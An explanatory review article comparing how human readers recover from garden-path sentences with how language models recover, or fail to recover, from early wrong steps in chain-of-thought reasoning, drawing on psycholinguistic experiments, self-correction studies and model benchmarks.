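# How language models recover, or fail to recover, from early wrong commitments in their reasoning

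## Early commitments in sentences and in reasoning

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. When it works through a problem in writing, it soon settles on what the question is asking, which quantity to compute first, and sometimes the answer itself. An early commitment is any interpretation, step or answer that a model or a human reader adopts near the start and that later text builds on. Many early commitments are correct. A model recovers from a wrong one when it reaches the correct answer anyway.

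Psycholinguists, who study how people produce and understand language, have long worked on a small version of this problem, usually with garden-path sentences. These are grammatical sentences whose openings invite an interpretation that a later word rules out. The name comes from the idiom "to lead someone up the garden path", which means to deceive them.

### A sentence read word by word

One common example is *While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods*. Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001) used it in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger* to study how completely readers give up a wrong reading.

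*While* opens a subordinate clause, so a main clause has to follow. *The man* is the subject of the subordinate clause and *hunted* is its verb, which can appear with or without an object. *The deer* could therefore be either the object of *hunted* or the subject of the main clause. A comma after *hunted* would have marked it as the subject, but without one, readers tend to take it as the object. *Making and Correcting Errors during Sentence Comprehension* (Frazier and Rayner, 1982) attributes this to a strategy it calls late closure, in which readers attach new words to the clause they are already working on where the grammar permits. Other theorists point to how often *hunt* occurs with an object, but they expect the same first reading.

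The next word, *ran*, needs a subject, and the only candidate is the phrase the reader has already taken as the object of *hunted*. The object reading must therefore be wrong.

The reader now has to make the deer the subject of *ran* and stop treating it as the object of *hunted*, so that the man is hunting something the sentence does not name. A reader who makes only the first change ends up thinking that the deer ran into the woods while the man hunted it. Psycholinguists call this a lingering misinterpretation, which means that a reader still believes, or is still influenced by, an interpretation that the sentence has ruled out. In the deer example, the misinterpretation could still be true, since a man hunting near a deer may well be hunting that deer. Christianson and colleagues have a clearer example, *While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed*. Anna dressed herself, yet readers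 often remain confident that she dressed the baby.

Reanalysis means replacing the first interpretation with one that fits the later evidence. *Syntactic Reanalysis in Human Language Processing* (Sturt, 1997) defines the idea precisely by treating reading as a series of states, one per word, each with a set of grammatical links such as the link between a verb and its object. A step from one state to the next involves reanalysis if it breaks at least one existing link, but not if it only adds links. In the deer sentence, the reader must break the link between *hunted* and *the deer*. Breaking a link is awkward for a standard language model, which can only add to the text so far.

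### A wrong step in a chain of thought

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer, and one instance of it is a trace. Take an invented problem. A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each, sells 15 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 3. How many bags does the baker fill? There are 48 rolls, 33 remain after the sale, and the answer is 11. Suppose that a model's trace begins like this:

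> Step 1: 4 × 12 = 48 rolls.
> Step 2: 48 − 15 = 36 rolls left.

The second step is wrong. From here the trace might continue in any of three ways.

| Continuation | Text after step 2 |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected | Step 3: 36 ÷ 3 = 12. Answer: 12 bags. |
| Overtly corrected | Step 3: 36 ÷ 3 = 12. Wait, 48 − 15 is 33, not 36. So 33 ÷ 3 = 11. Answer: 11 bags. |
| Silently corrected | Step 3: 33 ÷ 3 = 11. Answer: 11 bags. |

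In the uncorrected version, the arithmetic in step 3 is correct, so someone who checked only that step would find no mistake. The step just carries the earlier error forward. Researchers use the term snowballing for a different effect, in which an early error makes further errors more likely. Whether that happens can't be determined from a single trace.

The other two versions both count as recovery. In overt recovery, the text states the correction. In silent recovery, the right number appears without any mention of the wrong one, which leaves a gap in the trace if it is read as an argument. The model may have redone the subtraction internally, or it may have arrived at 11 before it wrote any of the steps, and the text alone does not show which. Researchers who study reading face a similar difficulty. In 2002, Meseguer, Carreiras and Clifton tracked readers' eyes as they jumped back from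 the end of a mild garden-path sentence to its main verb or to the start of the ambiguous part. They allowed that readers may also reanalyze a sentence covertly, without their eyes jumping back.

Most current frontier systems are reasoning models, according to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026). Developers train these models to write long chains of thought, usually through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, or by training them on the outputs of another reasoning model. Engels and colleagues explain that a standard model can carry out only a limited number of consecutive operations before it produces its next piece of text, so any long sequence of dependent operations has to pass through what it writes. A wrong step in the chain can therefore be an input to everything after it.

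### Why a correction does not erase the error

Models read and write in tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or short strings of digits. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the end of the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. Models that work like this are autoregressive. For a question $x$ and an output $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the probability of the whole output is a product with one factor per token:

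$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of a token given the question and all the output before it. Once "36" is in the trace, every later factor is conditioned on "36" just as it is on the words of the question.

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the word. In base 2, a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and a word with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10. If a model has taken *the deer* as an object, *ran* should have a high surprisal, so researchers use high surprisal at such a word as a sign of a garden path.

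Earlier text affects later predictions through a mechanism called attention. For each token, the model computes internal states, one long list of numbers per layer of the network. At a new token, attention gives a weight to the states of every earlier token and draws most on those with the highest weights. A token's states never depend on later tokens, so they stay the same as the text grows. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) applies this to the deer sentence. The model computes the states of *the deer* under the object reading, before it processes *ran*, and those states remain available unchanged. Only the states of *ran* and the words after it can encode the corrected reading.

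Likewise, in the baker's rolls example, a model can write "33, not 36", and later tokens can draw on the 33 and give the 36 little weight, but both stay in the text. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026), which proposes a way to erase and regenerate faulty segments, treats this permanence as the main structural weakness of autoregressive generation, because the model cannot itself roll back an early error. The error need not spread, however. The later factors in the product above can still favour correct tokens, and an ordinary model can produce both the overt and the silent continuations in the table.

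Experimenters can measure how much the leftover text matters. Ding gave models short texts in which, for example, a meeting was on Thursday and a correction then moved it to Monday. The models had to complete a sentence confirming the day. In the comparison texts, Thursday was the day of a dinner instead, so the word still appeared but not as a superseded fact about the meeting. Across 200 such items, in eight of nine models, the odds of the superseded value against the correct one were roughly 2 to 10 times as high as in the comparison texts. The models did not necessarily answer "Thursday", since the correct day may still have been far more likely. The texts were also templates a couple of sentences long, very different from real reasoning traces. Still, the result supports Ding's conclusion that appending a correction is a weaker intervention than removing the corrected text. In six of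 the nine models, the old value influenced the answer through later positions in the text, including the correction itself. This can happen because the model computes the states of a correction while attending to the text it corrects.

Some experimental systems avoid this restriction. DiffusionGemma, the Google DeepMind model that Engels and colleagues studied, starts from a block of random tokens and refines the whole block in repeated passes, so any token may change until the passes end. For longer outputs, it adds the finished block to the prompt and starts another, after which the finished block can no longer change. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (2025) describes a sampling method that revisits a window of recent tokens and may replace some of them. *Reviser* (2026) goes further and describes models that can delete what they have written. More than 90% of their outputs contain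 a deletion, but the tokens they delete most are commas and words like "the", so frequent deletion is not in itself evidence that a model is repairing its reasoning.

### Noticing, locating and repairing

To recover overtly from the baker's 36, a model has to notice that something is wrong, find the step where the error began, and correct that step and whatever depends on it. Here, that means replacing the 36 and the 12 that came from it while keeping the 48.

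Research on human readers divides recovery in much the same way. Sturt separates diagnosis, the search for the decision that caused the breakdown, from cure, the search for a better one. *Recovery from Misinterpretations* (2020) describes the sequence for a reader who has taken the word *ball* in the wrong sense. The reader first detects that the text is no longer coherent, then identifies *ball* as the source of the problem, and then retrieves its other meaning, a dancing event, and fits it to the sentence.

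Readers can notice that they have misread a sentence without finding where they went wrong, as two examples from Frazier and Rayner show. In *The linguists knew the solution to the problem would not be easy*, the words *would not* lack a subject, and the suitable noun phrase just before them strongly hints at the correction. In *The horse raced past the barn fell*, *fell* also lacks a subject, but the words before it already make a complete and sensible sentence. The mistake is back at *raced*, which here means "that was raced". Frazier and Rayner suggested that readers focus on where to put *fell* and so look in the wrong place.

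In a reasoning trace, too, the place where an error shows up can be mistaken for the place where it began. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) asks a model to find the first bad step in its own failed solution, and warns it that a misread problem or an unjustified assumption "can look fine for several follow-on steps" before the answer comes out wrong. Finding that step is useful because a program outside the model can then erase it. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) has models write their reasoning as separate thoughts and identify the faulty one. The procedure then generates a new continuation from the last correct thought.

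Models can also correct errors while showing little sign of recognising them. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, collected wrong solutions to school arithmetic problems from three models and tested separately whether each model could recognise its own errors and whether it could correct them. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its wrong solutions as wrong but corrected only 26.8%. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. Li suggests that a model may fix an error by accident when it solves the problem again, without recognising what was wrong. Li ran the recognition test only on wrong solutions, however, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. All the models are old by now, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but testing recognition and correction separately is still useful.

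To recover from an early mistake, a model must notice that something is wrong, locate the faulty step and repair it. Experimenters often do some of this work themselves, which affects how to interpret any study of recovery. Telling a model that its answer is wrong removes the need to notice the error, and pointing to the faulty step leaves only the repair. Self-correction, in the strict sense, means that a model corrects its own output with no outside information about what is wrong. This is the hardest version because the model must do all three tasks itself, unless it happens to reach the right answer by solving the problem afresh.

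### Where the comparison with sentences may fail

In the deer sentence, the writer supplies the evidence against the first reading, the word *ran*, and the reader reaches it whatever they believe. A reasoning trace has no such outside source. After "48 − 15 = 36", the model that made the mistake also generates the next tokens, and it predicts them from text that includes the mistake. The model has to produce any evidence against the 36 itself, for instance by redoing the subtraction.

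The likelihood of that must depend partly on the error. Because 36 divides evenly by 3, the wrong trace reaches 12 without anything looking amiss. If the model had written 34, step 3 would have given eleven and a third bags, and the fraction would have been a clue even without rechecking the subtraction. The question also stays in the context, so a model that has misread it can still reread it. A model that runs code or consults other tools again gets outside evidence. A failed test reveals an error roughly as *ran* does, though correction prompted by it no longer counts as self-correction in the strict sense.

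The two errors also differ in when they can be detected. A reader who takes the deer as the object has made a reasonable choice given the words so far, and only a later word shows that it is wrong. The subtraction was wrong as soon as the model wrote it, and the text already contained everything needed to reject it. A misread question is closer to a garden path than an arithmetic slip is. Garden-path results are therefore better evidence about repair (what happens to an interpretation after contrary evidence appears) than about whether a model would notice the problem unprompted.

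Researchers study recovery through reading experiments with people and with models, mathematical theory, unaltered model outputs, benchmarks of self-correction, and planted errors, which are mistakes that experimenters insert into a trace before the model continues it. Others measure a model's internal states, partly to test how faithful its chain of thought is, that is, how far the written steps reflect what determined the answer. Still others change how models are trained or sampled and test whether they recover more often.

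## What reading experiments show about people

Researchers can measure recovery from a garden-path sentence either while the reader is on the word that rules out their first interpretation or after the sentence is over. The two measurements give rather different impressions of how well people recover.

### Eye movements at the disambiguating word

Frazier and Rayner recorded the eye movements of 16 students. One of their garden-path sentences was *Since Jay always jogs a mile seems like a very short distance to him*, where *a mile* at first looks like the object of *jogs* but is the subject of *seems*. In the control sentence, *Since Jay always jogs a mile this seems like a short distance to him*, *a mile* is the object of *jogs*. Longer versions used *a mile and a half*. None of the sentences contained commas.

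Readers spent 68 milliseconds per letter on the long garden-path sentences and 50 on the long controls, compared with 57 and 55 on the short versions. In the long garden-path sentences, readers slowed down as soon as they reached the disambiguating words. Their last fixation (a pause of the eye on one spot) before those words averaged 236 milliseconds, and their first fixation on them averaged 301. The controls showed no reliable change.

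Frazier and Rayner concluded that readers usually reanalyze a garden-path sentence selectively, using the kind of breakdown to work out where the mistake is. In sentences like Jay's, 38% of backward eye movements went straight from the disambiguating words to the ambiguous phrase, which was the most common route. There was little sign that readers who had just hit *seems* started again from the first word or worked back through the sentence step by step. Returns to the beginning nearly always started from the very end of the sentence.

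In the control sentences, where there was nothing to repair, 30% of backward movements took the same route, compared with 38% in the garden-path sentences. But the garden-path sentences produced 70% of all the backward movements in this set, so in absolute terms the route was about three times as common there. People also reread to confirm what they already think, so looking back doesn't prove that they are correcting a mistake. Some readers plainly didn't know where to look. In a pattern that Frazier and Rayner called "chaos", they made long fixations and short hops forward to the end of the sentence, then went back to the beginning.

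Frazier and Rayner also checked comprehension. About once every ten sentences, they asked the students about an arbitrary aspect of the sentence they had just read, and the students were almost always right. But readers can answer such questions correctly even when they have misread the sentence, as the next set of experiments showed.

### What readers believe afterwards

Christianson and colleagues asked readers directly about the misreading. After *While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods*, they asked *Did Bill hunt the deer?* The correct answer was "no". In one experiment, 36 students saw the words one at a time at a fixed pace. In another, 36 different students read whole sentences at their own speed. The long versions of the sentences added *that was brown and graceful* after *deer*. The table gives the percentage who answered "yes".

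| Sentence | One word at a time: short | One word at a time: long | Whole sentence: short | Whole sentence: long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods | 44.0 | 51.2 | 28.6 | 43.7 |
| While Bill hunted the deer paced in the zoo | 20.2 | 43.7 | 11.1 | 31.4 |
| While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods (control) | 21.4 | 31.0 | 10.7 | 16.3 |

The control has no garden path, so its errors show how often people say "yes" for other reasons. Plausibility made a large difference. Few people hunt in zoos, and the zoo sentence with the short phrase produced no more errors than the control. Lengthening the phrase raised errors on the zoo sentence by more than 20 percentage points in both experiments, compared with 6 to 10 points in the control. Readers who got the plausible garden-path sentences wrong were about as confident as those who got them right,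 at roughly 3.2 on a four-point scale.

Failing to notice the problem does not fully explain these readers' mistakes. In a further experiment, 24 students read sentences such as *As Harry chewed the steak that was brown and juicy fell to the floor*. They were wrong 11.7% of the time when asked whether the steak fell to the floor, compared with 62.1% when asked whether Harry chewed the steak. So they usually understood that the steak fell, but often still thought Harry had chewed it.

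Some of those errors are ordinary inference. When Christianson and colleagues removed the garden path by reversing the clauses (*The steak that was brown and juicy fell to the floor as Harry chewed*), students still said 49.2% of the time that Harry chewed the steak. Verbs like *dressed* give a cleaner test because, without an object, they rule out that inference. For sentences like the one about Anna and the baby, lengthened with *that was small and cute*, 65.6% of answers were wrong, compared with 12.5% when the clauses were reversed. In another experiment, 57.3% of answers were wrong without a comma, compared with 11.5% when a comma removed the garden path. Each of these experiments had only 16 participants, but gaps of around 50 points are hard to explain by chance or inference.

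The question *Did Anna dress the baby?* puts the misreading into words, so it might revive an interpretation that the reader had dropped. In *The activation of inappropriate analyses in garden-path sentences*, Van Gompel, Pickering and colleagues (2006) avoided this problem by using structural priming, the tendency to reuse a sentence structure one has just read. Their participants read a garden-path sentence and then completed a fragment such as *While the nurse washed*. According to Ding, who later adapted the method for language models, 33.6% of completions in the first experiment gave the verb an object, compared with 29.1% after a version of the sentence with a disambiguating comma. The difference is only 4.5 points, but nobody had asked the participants about the first sentence, and they reused a structure that the sentence had ruled out.

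Readers can find a garden path sentence easier to read and still misinterpret it. Ding cites 2020 work by Fujita and Cunnings in which reading an unambiguous sentence first made a later garden path easier to read but did not remove the lingering misinterpretation. Evidence that readers quickly adapt to garden paths through exposure is weaker, because the effect is small and other researchers have had trouble replicating it.

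### Whether a longer commitment is harder to undo

Ferreira and Henderson (1991) had earlier found length effects like those in the table when they asked people whether sentences were grammatical. People accepted *After the Martians invaded the town was evacuated* 69% of the time, but only 18% of the time when *the town* was lengthened to *the town that the city bordered*. Similar lengthening lowered acceptance much less in sentences without the garden path, from 82% to 64%.

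It also mattered where the extra words came: reanalysis was fairly easy after adjectives before the noun, but hard after modifiers that followed it. Ferreira and Henderson explain this by saying that readers give a phrase its role in the sentence when they reach its main noun. Readers have therefore only just given *the brown and juicy steak* the wrong role when they reach *fell*, but they gave it to *the steak that was brown and juicy* several words earlier. Christianson and colleagues found the same pattern in what readers believed: 50.8% wrongly said that Harry chewed the steak in the first case and 73.3% in the second. However, Sturt, Pickering and Crocker found no such effect of noun position in a 1999 study of reading times.

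*Evidence for Self-Organized Sentence Processing* (Tabor and Hutchins, 2004) proposes a mechanism for this, called digging-in. In the paper's computer model, each word activates a small piece of sentence structure, and these pieces form links. A link grows in proportion to its current strength, the activation of the pieces it joins and how well they fit together, so links that are already strong gain the most. In *As the author wrote the book describing Babylon grew*, the wrong link between *wrote* and *the book* keeps strengthening while the reader goes through *describing Babylon*, although those words offer no new evidence for it. This makes the link harder to displace when the reader reaches *grew*, which needs *the book* as its subject.

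Tabor and Hutchins tested the prediction on 48 students, using control sentences in which *wrote* had its own object (*As the author wrote the essay the book describing Babylon grew*). As predicted, the extra phrase slowed the reading of *grew* more in the garden-path sentences than in the controls. But *grew* was always the last word, and readers often pause at the end of a sentence to work out its meaning. Tabor and Hutchins acknowledged that their experiment could not rule this out as the cause of the delay. Earlier eye-tracking results conflicted. Frazier and Rayner's readers had more trouble after long ambiguous phrases, but in a 1993 experiment by Ferreira and Henderson, readers spent longer on the first disambiguating word after short ones.

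Maina-Kilaas and Levy (2026), in *Revisiting Real-Time Digging-In Effects*, separated the two possibilities by varying whether the sentence ended at the disambiguating word or continued. In their first experiment, 167 people built each sentence by repeatedly choosing which of two words could come next. This task, called Maze, ties delays closely to particular words. In the second, 225 people pressed a button to reveal each word in turn, as in the 2004 study. Garden paths slowed readers by about 450 milliseconds in Maze and about 70 in the second experiment when the sentence continued.

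Longer ambiguous phrases did not reliably increase that delay. When the sentence continued past the disambiguating word, longer phrases tended to shorten the delay slightly in both experiments. A trend towards digging-in appeared only when that word ended the sentence, and it was not statistically significant in either experiment. Maina-Kilaas and Levy describe their data as inconclusive about whether longer phrases help, and they tested only one type of garden path. Even so, their results give good reason to doubt that a wrong reading becomes harder to give up simply because the reader has held it for longer.

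This leaves intact the large length effects that several experiments have found on grammaticality judgments and comprehension, but it changes what we can conclude from them. Readers who hold a misreading for longer more often keep part of it, but the cause may lie in what they do after the contrary word, when they work out what the whole sentence meant. Frazier and Rayner had suggested something in between, that a wrong structure is harder to revise once it has affected the reader's understanding of the meaning.

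### Competing explanations

On the serial account, a reader builds one interpretation and revises it if it fails. Frazier and Rayner favoured this account partly because their results counted against two rival views. Readers did not slow down in the ambiguous phrase, as they should have done if they were working out every interpretation at once. They also had more trouble with one outcome than with the other, whereas readers who postponed the decision should have found both equally hard. Frazier and Rayner allowed that these arguments work only against the simplest versions of the rival views.

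In a more flexible rival account, readers consider several interpretations at once, ranked by how likely they seem. The object reading of *the deer* starts well ahead, and *ran* is hard to process because it promotes an interpretation from far down the ranking. Traxler (2014) points out that accounts of this kind have to explain how alternatives rise and fall in prominence, and that many of them appeal to context and the reader's experience with particular words. Surprisal theory quantifies the idea by tying a word's difficulty to its surprisal. Extra words in the ambiguous phrase should then matter only if they change how expected the next verb is, which fits the absence of a digging-in effect. But the theory has trouble explaining the size of the garden-path effect. When Maina-Kilaas and Levy used 16 language models to estimate readers' expectations, the estimates predicted only about a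 third of the delay in Maze. Either the estimates don't match what readers expect, or readers do extra work that a ranking of interpretations leaves out.

Neither account, in its basic form, explains why so many people think that Anna dressed the baby. If reanalysis succeeds, the first interpretation should be gone, and if it fails, readers should not know who spat up on the bed. If readers instead rank the interpretations, the one in which Anna dressed the baby should fall to the bottom, because *spit* is strong evidence against it. Christianson and colleagues add that if two complete interpretations were still competing when the question came, readers should have been less confident than they were.

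The paper's explanation is good-enough processing, an idea that Fernanda Ferreira, one of its four authors, had developed in earlier work with John Henderson. Readers stop once they have an interpretation that seems adequate. *Spit* needs a subject, so the reader takes *the baby* as its subject, but nothing then forces the reader to go back and remove *the baby* as the object of *dressed*. This predicts that readers will answer questions about the main clause well and questions about the subordinate clause poorly, as they did. It also explains the zoo result, since an absurd interpretation is less likely to seem adequate. It is less helpful for predicting exactly where a reader will stop.

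Christianson and colleagues also considered whether readers might complete the repair and then blend the old meaning with the new one, because hunting a deer is one way of hunting something. This blend would not work for the sentence about Anna, because dressing a baby does not entail dressing oneself.

"Incomplete" reanalysis can mean two things. A reader may never fully build the correct structure, or may build it without erasing the earlier one. The yes-or-no answers from 2001 are consistent with both possibilities. Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013) ran two eye-tracking experiments to separate them in *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations*. The results favored the second, in which the first structure remains and competes with the correct one. This also fits the priming result, since a structure that persists is available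 for reuse. Christianson and Ferreira co-wrote the 2013 paper, so it is better read as refining the 2001 account than as rejecting it.

### Revisions that keep an attachment and revisions that undo one

These accounts deal mostly with what survives a repair, whereas Sturt and Crocker, in a series of papers in the late 1990s, examined why some repairs are much easier than others. In Tabor and Hutchins's summary, Sturt and Crocker hold that monotonic changes, which only add to the existing structure, are easier than non-monotonic changes, which undo part of it.

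In *The linguists knew the solution to the problem would not be easy*, *the solution* first seems to be what the linguists knew. When *would not* arrives, the reader can keep *the solution* inside the phrase that *knew* introduces and insert a new clause around it. In the deer sentence, by contrast, *the deer* has to leave the clause containing *hunted* altogether. Early versions of the theory applied this test to the tree of phrases, and later versions applied it to the roles that verbs assign, such as who hunts and what is hunted.

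Frazier and Rayner's data only loosely support this distinction. They tested both kinds of sentence, and the ones like Jay's, which require the reader to undo an attachment, drew 70% of all backward eye movements. But the overall slowing was nearly the same, at 10 milliseconds per letter against 9. The two sets also differed in other ways. Half of the sentences like Jay's were three clauses run together without punctuation, which would be awkward to read anyway.

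A natural extension of the theory is that undoing two attachments should be harder than undoing one. Tabor and Hutchins compared the two cases in an experiment with 27 students. In *As the author wrote the book that she envisioned grew rapidly in her mind*, the reader has to detach *the book* from *wrote*. Without *that*, readers also tend to take *she envisioned* as the main clause, and then have to undo both decisions. The students slowed down more just after *grew* when *that* was missing. Ferreira and Henderson had found a slight difference in the opposite direction when they collected grammaticality judgments on similar sentences, so the result depends at least partly on the task. The theory also makes no prediction about length, because a longer phrase doesn't change the number of attachments to undo.

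### Predictions for other systems that commit early

If these findings reflect a general problem with committing early, and not just the habits of English-speaking students, other systems should also tend to correct what the new evidence directly contradicts but keep some conclusions drawn from the old commitment. In the baker's problem, a system might change 36 rolls to 33 and still answer 12 bags. An experimenter could find such errors by asking about whatever depended on that commitment. Asking only about the corrected item would not reveal them, just as asking whether the steak fell to the floor would not reveal a reader's mistake.

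Mistakes that remain plausible should last longer than mistakes that later material makes absurd, and high confidence should be poor evidence that a mistake has been fully repaired. Even after a system answers correctly, the interpretation it abandoned may slightly bias what it produces next. Detecting this bias would require comparing the system's output with its output on closely matched material where the wrong interpretation never arose. Corrections that add to existing work should also succeed more often than those that require withdrawing several earlier steps.

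The human results suggest that the longer a wrong interpretation has been held, the more often part of it should survive into the final answer. However, the length of time may make no visible difference at the moment contrary evidence arrives.

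## How language models handle garden-path sentences

Researchers mostly test language models on garden-path sentences by measuring surprisal at the disambiguating word, asking questions about the finished sentence, or checking whether the abandoned reading affects the text that follows. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### Surprisal at the disambiguating word

A standard model does about as much computation at *ran* as at any other word, so researchers have no pause to time. Instead, they convert the model's surprisal into a predicted reading delay. They use ordinary sentences to estimate how many extra milliseconds people spend on a word for each extra bit (the base-2 unit) of surprisal, then apply that rate to garden-path sentences.

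In 2024, Huang and colleagues studied the reading times of 2,000 people, who pressed a key to reveal each word. Some sentences were like *The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm*, where *fed* means "who was fed". People took over 300 milliseconds longer to read *remained* and the next two words than when the sentence included *who was*. For GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, leaving out *who was* raised the surprisal of these words by about 4 bits. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) explain in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* that, at roughly 2 milliseconds per bit, this predicts a delay of 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times too small. Predicting 300 milliseconds at that rate would require a difference of 150 bits, so leaving out *who was* would have to make the words about $10^{45}$ times less likely.

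The gap might arise because models keep more readings of a sentence in play than people can. Timkey and colleagues tested this with models that predict each word from explicit analyses of the sentence's structure, called parses. The probability of the next word $w$ is then a weighted average over every parse $s$ that the model has kept:

$$P(w \mid \text{context}) = \sum_s P(w \mid s, \text{context})\,P(s \mid \text{context})$$

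As an invented example, suppose a model assigns 95% weight to the reading in which the girl feeds the lamb and 5% to the correct one. If *remained* has a probability of 0.0001 under the wrong reading and 0.2 under the correct one, the word's overall probability is about 0.01, or 6.6 bits of surprisal. If the model had kept only the wrong reading, the surprisal would be 13.3 bits.

Timkey and colleagues trained 20 such models and varied the number of parses they kept from 1 to 1,000. Keeping fewer parses increased the garden-path effect, and the best results came from keeping between 2 and 10. With only one, the parses were so poor that *remained* was about equally surprising with and without *who was*. The researchers also tried removing every parse that fitted the correct reading. The predicted delays were still far too small, so the models gave *remained* too much probability even when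 it was ungrammatical under the only reading they had left. Timkey and colleagues think this suggests that people have a separate reanalysis process. They also cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which surprisal could explain the delay when readers didn't look back, but badly underpredicted how often they looked back.

In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) instead trained GPT-2 further so that its surprisal would match people's reading times on garden-path sentences. They then tested it on sentences with different ambiguous verbs and disambiguating words. The table shows how much of the human delay the smallest version of GPT-2 predicted at the word after *remained*.

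| Garden-path sentence | What removes the ambiguity | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm | *who was* before *fed* | 7% | 73% |
| The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm | *that* after *found* | 19% | 83% |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm | a comma after *attacked* | 15% | 73% |

Training on only one type of sentence also improved predictions for the other two, and the retrained models predicted reading times on ordinary texts better than before. So surprisal may still account for the human delay, despite the failure of off-the-shelf models. But reading times include the effects of any reanalysis people did, and the training may have taught the model to imitate those effects. To check whether their method could imitate any delay, Yoshida and colleagues trained models on one that researchers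 usually attribute to memory, and even the best model captured only 22% of it. They still worry that surprisal theory becomes impossible to refute if researchers can train a model in any way they like.

Another possibility is that surprisal reflects both how unexpected a word is and how much it changes the probabilities of different sentence structures. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (Zhou, Stanojević and Hale, 2026) separates these two quantities. *The dog chased the table* is more surprising than *The dog chased the cat*, but the last word of each leaves the structure much the same. In *The old man the boat*, the second *the* changes the reading of *man* from a noun to a verb. Zhou and colleagues measured the change in structure with a parser that recomputes its whole analysis at each new word, and found that this measure fitted garden-path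 reading times better than surprisal did. The measure has an adjustable parameter that controls how heavily large changes count, which gives it more flexibility to fit the data.

All this work is about why people slow down on garden-path sentences. It shows that models are sensitive to these sentences, but a model's surprisal at *ran* does not indicate which reading it ends up with.

### Two readings at once

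Models may need less repair than people if they have not fully committed to the first reading. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) looked for both readings inside two small models, Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's internal states as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features responded to grammatical roles, such as subjects, objects or the ends of subordinate clauses.

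In a sentence that begins with words like *After the politician signed the bill*, *the bill* is the object of *signed* if a comma comes next, and the subject of a new clause if *was* comes next. Pythia gave the comma a higher probability. Hanna and Mueller turned the subject features up and the object features off, and adjusted the features for clause endings, which made *was* more likely than the comma. Changing the same number of random features had no effect, which suggests that the grammatical features helped cause the prediction.

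Features for both readings were active at once, before any disambiguating word appeared. A probe (a small classifier trained to read information from internal states) also gave both readings some probability. Part of what looks like recovery may therefore be a shift of weight towards a reading that was already active. However, the features that Hanna and Mueller identified by hand did not reproduce all of Pythia's behaviour, so other mechanisms also contributed.

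### Answers about the finished sentence

In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) asked people and models the same questions. Each question followed a sentence like *While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods* and was either simple, such as whether the deer ran into the woods, or about the misreading, such as whether the man hunted the deer. People saw the sentence one word at a time and had five seconds to answer. They answered 95.4% of the simple questions correctly, but only 37.0% of the questions about the misreading.

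The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 78% on average, and Gemma-27B came second with 74%. Both models are now old, and neither score is directly comparable with the human one, because the models could see the whole sentence and had no time limit. The patterns of errors are more informative. Most models, like people, did better when the sentence had no garden path and when the misreading was implausible. The garden path also made more difference with verbs like *washed*, which can mean "washed himself". Asking the models to reason step by step first did not significantly change the results.

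Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their questions. They counted "yes" as wrong, but with a verb like *hunted*, the accurate answer is "not necessarily". Their paraphrasing test partly avoids this problem. They asked models to split each sentence in two, as in *The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods*, and checked whether *deer* ended up in the same sentence as *hunted*. Nearly all the models were over 90% accurate on the unambiguous versions, and every model did worse on the garden paths.

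The same three researchers later tested 31 models on four kinds of garden path and three other difficult structures. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) reports that GPT-5, set to low reasoning effort, averaged 46.8% correct on the garden paths and 93.7% on the other structures. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each kind of garden path, where the expected answer was always "no".

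| Sentence | Question | People | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods | Did the man hunt the deer? | 13.3 | 32 | 87 |
| The complex houses married soldiers | Are there complex houses? | 18.5 | 45 | 81 |
| The policeman saw the lights were off | Did the policeman see the lights? | 29.7 | 45 | 92 |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime | Did the chef hire someone? | 41.7 | 65 | 94 |

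The low-effort scores reflect more than garden paths. On sentences like the one about the deer, GPT-5 was no more accurate when the clauses were reversed to remove the ambiguity, probably because it was inferring that a man hunting near a deer was hunting that deer. On the other three kinds of sentence, it did better on the unambiguous versions. A general bias towards answering "yes" or "no" could also affect the scores, and might explain why an 11-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 60.3% on garden paths while the 90-billion-parameter version averaged 33.3%.

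More reasoning clearly helped GPT-5, but it often hurt smaller models. With reasoning turned on, Qwen-8B lost 27 points on the deer sentences and 19 on sentences like *The complex houses married soldiers*, though it gained on the other two kinds. Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that garden paths are unusually hard for models because models have to discard a wrong interpretation, whereas the other structures mainly test memory or logic. GPT-5's results on the deer sentences give this little support, because removing the garden path did not raise its accuracy.

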